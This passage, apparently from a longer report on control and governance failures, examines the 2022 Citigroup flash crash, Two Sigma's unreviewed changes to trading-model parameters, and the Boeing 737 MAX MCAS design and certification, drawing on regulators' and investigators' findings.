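Mellor (2022), in *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash*, reported that Sweden's main share index dropped 7.9% and that the crash briefly wiped €300 billion off European shares. That loss was more than 200 times the value of the shares Citigroup sold. Prices recovered most of their losses during the day, and the Swedish index closed 1.9% below its opening level.

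The British bank holiday made the fall worse. European markets had about a quarter less liquidity than normal, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*, so each sale moved prices further. John Plassard of the Swiss firm Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the mistake mattered less than the other firms' algorithms and automatic sell orders that it triggered. The FCA stated only that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with the fall, while Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, held that the orders caused a market disruption.

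The Nasdaq exchange in Stockholm found no fault in its own systems and let the trades stand. Citigroup's $48 million loss was about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold.

### Incidents and warnings, 2018–2022

The PRA described three earlier incidents in Citigroup's London share-trading business. The first, in May 2018, involved the same Electronic Execution desk. A client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell 3.5 million shares of one company at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The desk split the buy order and resent part of it, but did not see the rejected sell order until after the market closed. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The desk's monitoring system did not link related orders or put the largest ones first.

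In the November 2020 incident involving the dismissed pop-up, a software update meant for clients' orders had also applied price limits to Citigroup's own baskets. Nobody had told the trading desk about the change. The loss was minor.

The third incident resembled Knight's more closely. In January 2021, Citigroup's technicians switched off a duplicate check in its order router. Because of a bug, this also disabled the control against repeated orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange, not Citigroup, spotted the problem, and the router generated more than a million orders before staff stopped it.

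Change control was weak elsewhere too. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes were increases. The traders did not know they needed approval.

Citigroup's auditors had also examined the desk behind the 2022 order. In June 2018 they judged 79% of the controls they tested to be effective. In November 2020 the figure was 61%, although they tested more controls the second time. They found that the desk relied heavily on manual work, using 87 spreadsheets and similar tools worldwide for tasks such as pricing and booking trades.

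The PRA criticised Citigroup's controls every year from 2018. In August 2020 it wrote to trading firms about the importance of automatic hard and soft blocks on large trades and asked them to assess themselves. Citigroup reported weaknesses on all 11 issues the PRA had raised and planned 59 improvements. In January 2022, three months before the crash, the PRA told Citigroup that its assessment had left out some of the points about preventive controls.

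Citigroup responded to these warnings by fixing a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had found, and it hired an outside consultant to check the work. The PRA did not cite any warning about the missing limit on baskets in London. But after four years of audits, letters and improvement plans, Citigroup still had not installed that limit there, although its New York desk already had one.

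### What Citigroup changed, and the fines

Citigroup made the most important corrections within 11 days:

- On 5 May it cut the hard block on a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million.
- By 6 May it had returned the price-movement threshold from 15% to 5%.
- On 13 May it added a $4 billion hard block on the whole basket, and extended the 95% volume block to orders that went through the algorithms.

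The new basket limit would still allow an order almost 70 times as large as the one the trader intended, but the other blocks would probably catch parts of it. The PRA's outside expert agreed that these steps would help to prevent a repeat. The expert also found a wider weakness. Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time and had never sent a mistaken order through the whole chain to see what each system did with it. Such a test might have revealed what happened after a trader overrode the soft warnings. Citigroup told the PRA it intended to finish the remaining work by the end of 2025.

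The FCA based its £27.8 million fine on revenue since May 2013 from the desks that used PTE. New York introduced its basket limit that month, so the FCA was treating the whole nine-year gap as part of the failure. The PRA imposed a further £33.9 million fine, bringing the British total to £61.6 million, according to the Bank of England.

BaFin imposed the third fine, of nearly €13 million, on Citigroup's German company. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) explains that the company had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to the London company. BaFin held that the German company was still responsible for designing a system that would catch manual errors. The three fines totalled about $92 million, nearly twice what the mistake cost Citigroup, whereas Knight's penalty was far smaller than its loss.

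Unclear ownership persists at other firms. In August 2025 the FCA published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which covered a sample of trading firms. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, some had not clearly defined who owned their pre-trade and post-trade controls.

### Was it a "fat-finger error"?

Press reports in 2022 called the mistake a "fat-finger error", traders' term for mistyping an order. After the fines, Citigroup similarly told Banking Dive that the matter "arose from an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes".

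This description has good support. The PRA agreed that a manual input error was the immediate cause. An experienced trader, not a program, used the wrong field, overlooked the correct total on the screen, dismissed hundreds of warnings without reading them and then confirmed a sale of $196 billion.

Manual error explains only how the order began. People who enter orders by hand will sometimes get them wrong, and the PRA called a hard block on the whole basket the primary control against fat-finger errors. Citigroup knew of this control and used it in New York. It had also already made a costly manual error in August 2020, when an employee who meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon sent them roughly $900 million, according to Banking Dive. Citigroup's statement also describes the correction too favorably, since the trader who made the error identified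 it without help from either monitoring team.

The mistake could have happened even with flawless software, because the trader would still have typed 58 million into the wrong field. But if the price feed had not failed and PTE had displayed $444 billion in the field the trader checked, the trader might well have stopped there. Substituting −1 for a missing price instead of displaying an error was arguably a software defect and certainly a contributing factor.

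The FCA found that the basket limit would have prevented the incident, whereas it is less clear whether most of Knight's missing controls would have contained the failure there. The limit was also an ordinary control by this report's standard, because British rules required suitable trading limits and Citigroup had used this one for nine years. The outside expert also identified missing controls that would have prevented the incident, and found that some of Citigroup's existing controls did not meet the firm's own policies or normal market practice.

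## Two Sigma, 2019–2023: a known access problem left open for four years

In March 2019, employees at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm, warned in writing that many of them could alter live trading models without anyone's approval. The firm restricted access three years later, but the new procedure still let unreviewed changes through. Between November 2021 and August 2023, one employee changed 14 models. As a result, some client funds earned over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others earned about $165 million less.

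Two Sigma is a quantitative firm, so computer models choose most of its trades. In 2023 it had about 2,000 employees and managed $60 billion.

The main source is a settled SEC order of January 2025 against two Two Sigma companies, which neither admitted nor denied its findings. The order draws on the firm's internal messages, and Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* describes the order in detail. The employee who changed the models was not part of the settlement, and the separate cases against him are unresolved.

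### Locked code and open parameters

A forecasting model consists of code, which sets out a calculation, and parameters, which are the numbers the calculation uses. A simple model might forecast a share's price change next week as *a* times its price change last week. The formula is in the code, and *a* is a parameter. If *a* is 0.5, the model forecasts that a share that rose 2% last week will rise 1% next week. If someone changes *a* to −0.5, the same code forecasts a fall of 1%.

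Two Sigma kept the code for its live models in a secure file called the Jar, which only its engineering team could update. As the models needed more parameters, researchers began storing the larger sets in a database called celFS and linking them to the code in the Jar. Researchers and various other staff could read and change the data in celFS. They could therefore change a live model's parameters without changing its code, and inspecting the Jar would not have revealed it.

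This arrangement also explains an early dispute about how serious the changes were. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) cites one person close to the matter, who said the employee had adjusted the models' calibration without altering the models themselves. Staff may well have regarded calibration as routine, but it can change a fund's trades as much as new code can.

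### What a decorrelation parameter does

The employee changed "decorrelation" parameters, which deal with overlap between models. If two models recommend the same share for much the same reason, a fund that follows both in full will buy more of it than it intended. Stempel reported for Reuters that Two Sigma required each new model to add to the existing forecasts instead of duplicating them.

The following example is invented and much simpler than a real trading system. Model A forecasts that a share will rise by 1.0%. Model B, which is newer, forecasts a rise of 1.1%, mostly from the same information. Before using B, the system subtracts what A has already contributed:

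B's adjusted forecast = B's own forecast − *d* × A's forecast

Here *d* is the decorrelation parameter. The fund adds A's forecast to B's adjusted forecast and buys $10 million of shares for each percentage point of the total.

| | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A's forecast | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| B's adjusted forecast | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Total | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Shares bought | $11 million | $21 million |
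| Gain or loss if the price moves 5% | $0.55 million | $1.05 million |

When *d* is zero, the fund holds nearly twice as many shares, although B adds hardly any new information. It will therefore make nearly twice as much if the price rises and lose nearly twice as much if it falls. B's contribution also looks 11 times larger, which would make its builder's work look better than it was.

If two equally good models make independent errors, using both doubles the expected profit but raises the typical swing in results by only about 41% (a factor of the square root of two). If the second model merely copies the first, the swing doubles too, so the fund takes more risk for the same expected profit. It could have had the same result by doubling its bet on the first model.

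### Warnings without a decision

The March 2019 memorandum was part of employees' effort to alert senior management. Several people and groups, including one of the firm's two co-founders, who shared the concern, proposed solutions but could not agree on which to adopt. The subject came up several more times, and in January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this" and that the firm was working towards letting only data engineers alter the database. According to the SEC, the changes to the 14 models had begun two months earlier.

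In May 2022 an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models. Staff restored them before the market opened, so the mistake did not affect any trades. Two Sigma had been warned about the access problem for three years, but it restricted access only in June, after a post-mortem of this accident.

Two Sigma's staff kept raising the problem and its managers discussed it, but the firm struggled to choose a solution. The word "Ignored" in the subheading of the SEC's (2025) press release, "Firm Ignored Material Vulnerabilities For Years", is therefore unfair to them. The problem seems to have had no owner. Many people had an opinion on access to celFS, but apparently nobody had the job of settling the matter by a certain date.

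A feud between the co-founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, may have contributed. In March 2023 the firm told regulators that the founders' disagreements over organisation and succession were affecting employees' ability to carry out key research and engineering initiatives, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Each founder controls roughly half of the business, so neither can outvote the other. The two have taken at least four disagreements to arbitration, and in October 2026 the firm was considering selling a stake to an outsider who could break ties, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma explores stake sale amid founders' governance dispute*. The SEC did not connect the feud with celFS, and the disclosure came four years after the first memorandum, so the connection is unproven.

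### Tickets that nobody reviewed

From June 2022, only certain engineers could change the parameters in celFS, and researchers had to request changes from them in writing, by submitting a ticket. The engineers carried out the requests without checking whether the changes made sense. The SEC found that the employee submitted tickets because he knew they "would not be substantively reviewed or questioned".

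Tickets made it much harder to overwrite a model by accident, which was the problem in May, and recorded who had asked for what. But the warnings at Two Sigma since 2019 had been about changes made without approval, and the tickets did not serve as approval because engineers always carried them out. Knight's response to its test-data loss in 2011 was similarly narrow.

A useful review would have needed someone who understood what the parameter did and could refuse the request. An engineer who receives a ticket to change a number from 1 to 0 can check that the right number goes in the right place, but that check won't show that a fund will now hold twice as many shares. To find that out, someone has to run the model with the old and new numbers and compare its forecasts with those of other models.

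Two Sigma required new models to make forecasts distinct from those of its other models, but it apparently checked this only when it approved a model for release, not when someone changed the parameters afterwards. A model could therefore pass the check and later become a near copy of another. Repeating the check after every significant change would have closed this gap.

No second technician checked the software installation at Knight, but a second person handled every ticket at Two Sigma. This may have given false comfort, because a change that has gone through an official procedure looks as if somebody has judged it safe.

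Two Sigma also did not monitor the celFS database until August 2023, 21 months after the changes started. According to Zuckerman and Chung, executives had noticed that summer that some models' forecasts were too similar, and traced this to the employee. Monitoring then identified the changes, which suggests that it could have done so much earlier, although by August staff had a good idea of what to look for.

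### Gains for some clients, shortfalls for others

The first press reports put the gains at $450 million and the losses at $170 million, somewhat higher than the SEC's later figures. Both sets of figures are estimates of the difference between what the funds earned and what they would have earned if nobody had changed the models, so a fund with a "loss" may still have made money.

According to the SEC's figures, the changes produced a net gain of at least $235 million. The columnist Matt Levine wrote in Money Stuff's *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator* (2023) that the changes had probably raised returns for a time while increasing risk. He compared them to rogue trading, in which a trader secretly takes more risk than the firm allows in the hope of a bonus. At a firm where computers choose the trades, an employee has to alter the computers' recommendations to do this.

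The net figure also does not show who gained and who lost. Two Sigma's own executives and employees had invested in some of the funds that did better, while clients bore most of the shortfall. An investment adviser has a duty to each client, so one client's gain does not make up for another's shortfall.

Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation and agreed to pay a $90 million penalty, split equally between the two companies. The SEC charged them with breaching their duties to clients by failing to deal reasonably with known weaknesses, and with compliance and supervision failures. Two Sigma responded that it had reported the problem itself in 2023, repaid clients promptly and improved its procedures and oversight.

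The penalty also covered a separate violation. Between 2019 and 2024, Two Sigma asked departing employees to state that they had not complained to any government agency, and those who refused risked losing pay and benefits. In the SEC's view, this discouraged whistleblowers. There is no public evidence that it kept anyone from reporting the celFS problem, but employees whose internal warnings had not got the problem fixed had little encouragement to report it outside the firm.

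### The cases against Jian Wu

On 11 September 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC brought separate cases against Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma. No court has ruled on the allegations in either.

In a civil complaint summarised in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Wu secretly changed at least 14 models he had created or helped to create. He allegedly told Two Sigma that the models produced unique forecasts when they in effect replicated those of other models. The SEC wants Wu to give up his gains, pay a penalty and be barred from working for investment advisers.

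The indictment charges Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, also alleges that Wu tested models on data that gave a misleading picture of how they would perform, and that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm had found him out. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive at the time. No arrest, plea or trial had become public by early December 2026.

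Wu's pay is central to both cases. He received $2.8 million for 2021 and about $23.5 million for 2022. Stempel reported that Two Sigma cancelled $8 million of performance grants for the two years but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses when the SEC sued. Whatever Wu's intentions were, the firm paid researchers based on how well their models appeared to perform and left them free to adjust those models.

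In December 2023, Wu petitioned a New York state court for the names of people he accused of defaming him. In the petition, he denied responsibility for the losses and blamed them on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions. He also claimed that researchers commonly changed their models without approval and that no policy covered what he had done. The court disposed of the case in March 2024.

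The SEC's order gives this defence some support because it faulted Two Sigma for lacking adequate written policies. Zuckerman and Chung could not establish in 2023 whether the firm had any rule against unauthorised calibration. A jury might doubt that a change was unauthorised if nobody had said who had to approve it. But weak controls would not explain misleading test data or an attempt at concealment. If prosecutors prove those allegations, Wu will struggle to argue that he thought he was following normal practice.

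### Misconduct and missing controls

Two Sigma is the clearest case of governance failure among the trading incidents. The harm occurred even though the code worked as written. Someone had altered the parameters deliberately, so testing for bugs would not have prevented the harm, even if the change could be called a configuration fault.

Restricting access alone would not have been enough, since the changes continued through tickets after June 2022. Restricted access combined with a real review would very probably have stopped most of them. Both controls were ordinary. Two Sigma already restricted changes to its code, and the veteran quantitative investor Aaron Brown told Zuckerman and Chung that well-run firms require disclosure and approval of every change, including calibrations. Brown had no knowledge of events at Two Sigma, so his remark is evidence only of industry practice.

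Hindsight bias is also less of a concern than at Knight, because Two Sigma's employees foresaw the danger and wrote it down. In Knight's case, the SEC had to argue that the firm should have foreseen the danger. Two Sigma's managers also had more than two and a half years to act before the first of the changes, compared with minutes for Knight's technicians.

The main objection is that one man's deliberate misconduct caused the harm. Two Sigma took this view in a letter to clients, calling the activity "intentional misconduct" that broke its internal procedures. Many employees had the same access for years, and no one else is publicly known to have abused it. A person willing to falsify tests, as prosecutors allege Wu did, might also have deceived a reviewer.

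If the allegations are true, Wu deserves most of the moral blame. The firm still bears some, because controls on who may change a system exist partly to guard against dishonest insiders, and large bonuses made dishonesty a foreseeable risk. The accident of May 2022 had also shown that the weakness was a problem even without dishonesty. If Wu's account is true instead, and researchers routinely changed live models without approval, the governance failure was worse than the SEC found.

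## Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019: divided responsibility for a flight-control function

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it, so the crashes began with a bad design rather than a coding mistake. The governance question is how that design passed review at Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and why the aircraft kept flying after the first crash.

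Several bodies with different interests have examined the case, so the evidence is better than for the trading firms. The longest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's staff spent 18 months on it, obtained about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed senior people at Boeing and the FAA. But only staff of the Democratic majority wrote it, and its wording is sometimes stronger than its evidence supports. The summary accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment", but the chapter on MCAS says it is difficult to know whether Boeing deceived anyone deliberately or showed poor judgement.

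### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX is a version of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted further forward and higher to clear the ground, and this changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back. The FAA wants the force needed to pull the column to change smoothly.

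Boeing's engineers first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they turned to software. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a large adjustable surface at the tail.

MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing lift. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of its nose to measure the angle. MCAS used only one sensor on each flight and switched to the other for the next.

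### How one false reading pushed the nose down

With a working sensor, MCAS stops by itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. With a sensor that reads far too high, the sequence is different:

1. The pilots retract the wing flaps after takeoff and fly by hand. MCAS can now activate.
2. The sensor reports a dangerously high angle, and MCAS moves the stabilizer to push the nose down.
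3. The pilots pull back on the column and use electric switches to move the stabilizer back.
4. MCAS resets. A few seconds later the reading is still too high, so it pushes the nose down again.

Bellamy (2019) reported that the sensor on the Indonesian aircraft read 21 degrees too high. If MCAS activated above 12 degrees (an invented figure), an aircraft climbing normally at 4 degrees would register 25 and trigger it. To bring the reading below 12, the pilots would have to lower the nose until the true angle fell below −9 degrees, with air striking the wing from above, which they could not sensibly do.

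### How its power grew

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare conditions at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, so a false angle reading alone would not have triggered it. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds, dropped the G-force condition and raised the limit on each stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. Without the G-force condition, one false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

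Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations if the pilot did not correct them. Two activations of the new version moved the stabilizer by 5 degrees. The original version would have needed nine activations to move it that far, although the force on the column also depends on speed.

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version compared at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power. A pilot could also switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

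### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a 737 MAX in Denpasar, Indonesia. Xtra Aerospace, a repair firm in Florida, had miscalibrated the sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A test after installation should have revealed the error. The mechanic supplied photographs of the work, but investigators found the photographs were of a different aircraft.

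MCAS activated on the next flight, to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely. The captain noted several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stabilizer's movements and the switches that had stopped them. Investigators concluded that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier fault, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019).

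The next day a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing 189 people.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after the aircraft left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

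### A chief engineer without engineers

MCAS formally had an owner at Boeing. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee's staff that he was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification. In March 2016, he and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, approved the stronger version of MCAS. Teal later acknowledged that he had not known that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had reacted too slowly to it in a simulator.

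The engineers reported to the heads of their own specialities, such as structures or propulsion, and not to Teal. He told the committee's staff that in one sense none of the engineers worked for him, and in another they all did. The committee blamed this arrangement for weak accountability at the top of the programme.

Teal approved this change without finding out what would happen if the sensor failed. His defence was that he relied on the engineers' advice. Many large engineering projects divide authority in a similar way, and nobody can know every function of an airliner in detail, but Boeing's engineers had brought this particular change to him for a decision.

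In December 2015 a lower-ranking engineer asked colleagues, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The same engineer raised concerns again in June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabilizer. When an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague saw that a pilot struggling against MCAS could gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position, but did not consider this a safety issue.

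At a meeting on 22 June 2016, Boeing's engineers decided against a redesign. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected pilots to manage a faulty sensor with familiar techniques. Unlike Two Sigma's managers, who had failed to reach a decision about a known weakness, Boeing's engineers reached one using out-of-date analysis. They had studied the effects of single and multiple failures before making MCAS stronger and did not repeat the study afterwards.

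### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The engineer who asked about the single sensor was also an "authorized representative", a Boeing employee permitted to check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA does not have enough staff to examine every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans.

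At first the FAA kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest stabilizer analysis and delegated that authority to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the analysis of the automatic flight system because some information needed correcting, but at the same time it let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

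An authorized representative acts on the FAA's behalf but depends on Boeing for pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel also found such pressure, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The House committee documented four occasions when representatives kept important information from the FAA or when the committee found no evidence that they had passed it on. It accepted that not all of these broke the rules.

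Boeing also had commercial reasons to present MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to "speed trim", an existing function. They recorded in their minutes that emphasising it as new could mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that it had never hidden MCAS, and had repeatedly told the FAA about it and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, and that calling it part of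 speed trim was technically accurate. The dispute is over emphasis, which can affect what a regulator chooses to examine closely.

### What the FAA's separate offices knew

On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing approved the stronger MCAS, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

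Teal said that Boeing should have told the FAA about the change by updating its certification plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing had not updated them. An international panel conducted the review, with members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe and other countries, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The foreign members had reason to find out what had gone wrong, because they had let the MAX fly in their own countries partly because of the FAA's approval. That made a gentle report less likely, even though the FAA's own head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, had set up the panel.

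The panel concluded that the FAA had known of MCAS only in fragments, given to groups that were not in touch with each other. Reuters quoted its finding that nobody had evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Certification of the MAX produced 88 "issue papers", documents that set out questions needing special attention, and none was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that the FAA's technical staff would probably have required one if they had fully understood MCAS. That paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators, the smaller tail surfaces that pilots control with the column.

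### What the pilots could do and what they knew

Pilots had the authority and the means to override MCAS. They could move the stabilizer back with electric switches on the control column. They could also disconnect the stabilizer's motor by flipping two "cutout" switches, then turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

The pilots lacked information. Boeing assumed that they would treat a false MCAS activation as a "runaway stabilizer", an emergency they already trained for, and the FAA assumed in its guidance that they would respond within four seconds. But a false sensor reading also produced airspeed and altitude warnings and made the control column shake. Boeing had never tested this combination in a simulator. The NTSB (2019) called on the FAA to consider such combinations of alerts when it judges how pilots will react. The international panel found no studies to support the FAA's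 guidance on reaction times.

Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In a 2012 simulator session, one test pilot dealt with a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". In aviation, "catastrophic" is a formal category, one above "hazardous", for failures that engineers expect to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

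The engineer who reported the session asked which category to use, given that some pilots might be too slow. Boeing chose "hazardous", citing "pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". Aircraft designers are not supposed to let the failure of a single part cause a catastrophe, so a higher rating would have made it very hard to justify using one sensor. Boeing then asked for MCAS to be removed from the manual, so the training it relied on did not mention the function that could cause the runaway.

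Boeing's engineers considered the test result important enough to mention in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, although one slow reaction does not show how often pilots would fail, and the test took place before Boeing made MCAS stronger. The House committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA about the result, and Boeing said the rules did not require it to. Teal and Leverkuhn did not know about the result either.

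After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA issued instructions to pilots that did not mention MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November 2018, after they asked about it. The Ethiopian crew still could not save their aircraft. Ethiopia's preliminary report indicated that they used the cutout switches but could not turn the trim wheel by hand, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast. Power then returned to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down a final time. The override was therefore reliable only if pilots used it early, and research on humans as a fallback has found that people are often slow to take over from failing automation.

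### An alert that did not work on most aircraft

Boeing included an alert called AOA Disagree on every MAX, meant to light up when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Because of a software defect, it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, so more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert.

Boeing missed the defect in the alert during a test in 2015 and found it in August 2017. Its staff decided to wait until 2020 to correct it, when a new version of the MAX was due, and an authorized representative agreed. They drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

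Boeing argued that the fault did not reduce safety, and the FAA agreed that its rules did not require the alert. But the alert was part of the design the FAA had approved, so every MAX should have had it.

The 21-degree error was more than twice the alert's threshold, so a working alert would probably have appeared on the flight to Jakarta the day before the Lion Air crash. It would have pointed mechanics to the new sensor, and they might have replaced it. It would have helped the Ethiopian crew less, since they had only minutes and already faced many other warnings.

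### The FAA's estimate of future crashes

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never corrected MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, which its staff expected by July 2019.

The House committee called this gambling with public safety. The estimate does look like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft, but it implied a much smaller risk for the months before the correction:

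- Fifteen crashes in 30 years is 0.5 a year for 4,800 aircraft.
- About 400 aircraft were in service by March 2019, which gives 0.5 × 400 ÷ 4,800, or about 0.04 crashes a year.
- Over seven months this comes to about 0.024, or one chance in 41.

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the fleet would take years to reach full size. The larger problem was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. The FAA already knew of false activations on two flights. One had crashed, and the crew of the other had needed a third pilot to find the answer. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give 50 times as many crashes, or about 1.2 before July. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, but they gave the FAA good reason to doubt its assumption.

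The estimate also did not reach everyone who needed it. In December 2019, a year after his agency produced it, Bahrami told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details.

### Where the investigators disagree

The main reviews agree that MCAS was badly designed. They differ on how much the pilots and airlines contributed.

| Review | Boeing and the FAA | Pilots, airlines and maintenance |
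|---|---|---|
| Indonesian investigators, 2019 | MCAS relied on one sensor, and pilots had no information about it | Miscalibrated sensor, incomplete fault reports and poor crew coordination |
| Ethiopian investigators, 2022 | MCAS caused the crash | Little about the crew's performance |
| NTSB, 2019–2023 | Boeing did not test the combined effect of the alerts | The Ethiopian crew and airline also contributed |
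| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | The FAA did not understand MCAS as a whole | Mostly outside its task, which was certification |

Indonesia's report has proved the most reliable. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Cranfield University, 2019) says it listed nine contributing factors, using a definition close to ICAO's. Boeing's design started the sequence of events, but the crash would not have happened without other failures. The report spreads responsibility widely without treating the pilots' mistakes as an excuse for the design.

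The Ethiopian report of December 2022 led to an unusual public dispute. The NTSB (2022), which had taken part in the investigation, published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report. It agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but said the crew's inadequate management of the aircraft was also part of the cause, as AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* explained. It also thought the airline had not prepared its pilots well enough. A month later, the NTSB (2023) released further objections.

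The two sides also disagree about whether the sensor was damaged in flight. Ethiopian investigators found no evidence that it was, such as a dead bird near the aircraft's path. The NTSB, which suspected a bird strike, replied that nobody had recovered the sensor and that the search had been only partial, according to *U.S. safety experts dispute Ethiopia 737 MAX crash findings*. Neither explanation is certain because the sensor is missing.

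Both sides have national interests. The Ethiopian government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. However, Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that French accident investigators also criticised Ethiopia for leaving out flight-recorder evidence about the crew. Their agreement makes the NTSB's criticism more credible, because the French had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, whose main rival, Airbus, is based in France.

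Better flying might have saved flight 302, but that does not rule out a governance failure. Boeing and the FAA had made the pilots' response part of the safety case for MCAS, so they needed to know how ordinary crews would respond. The NTSB found that in all three flights with false activations, the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed.

### Did the certification follow the rules?

Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that it had not analysed a false reading from one sensor in its failure assessment of the flight-control function, and had not repeated the assessment after the function was redesigned. Boeing concluded that neither omission broke the rules. A February 2019 draft of an internal FAA review reached the same conclusion, although it found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency.

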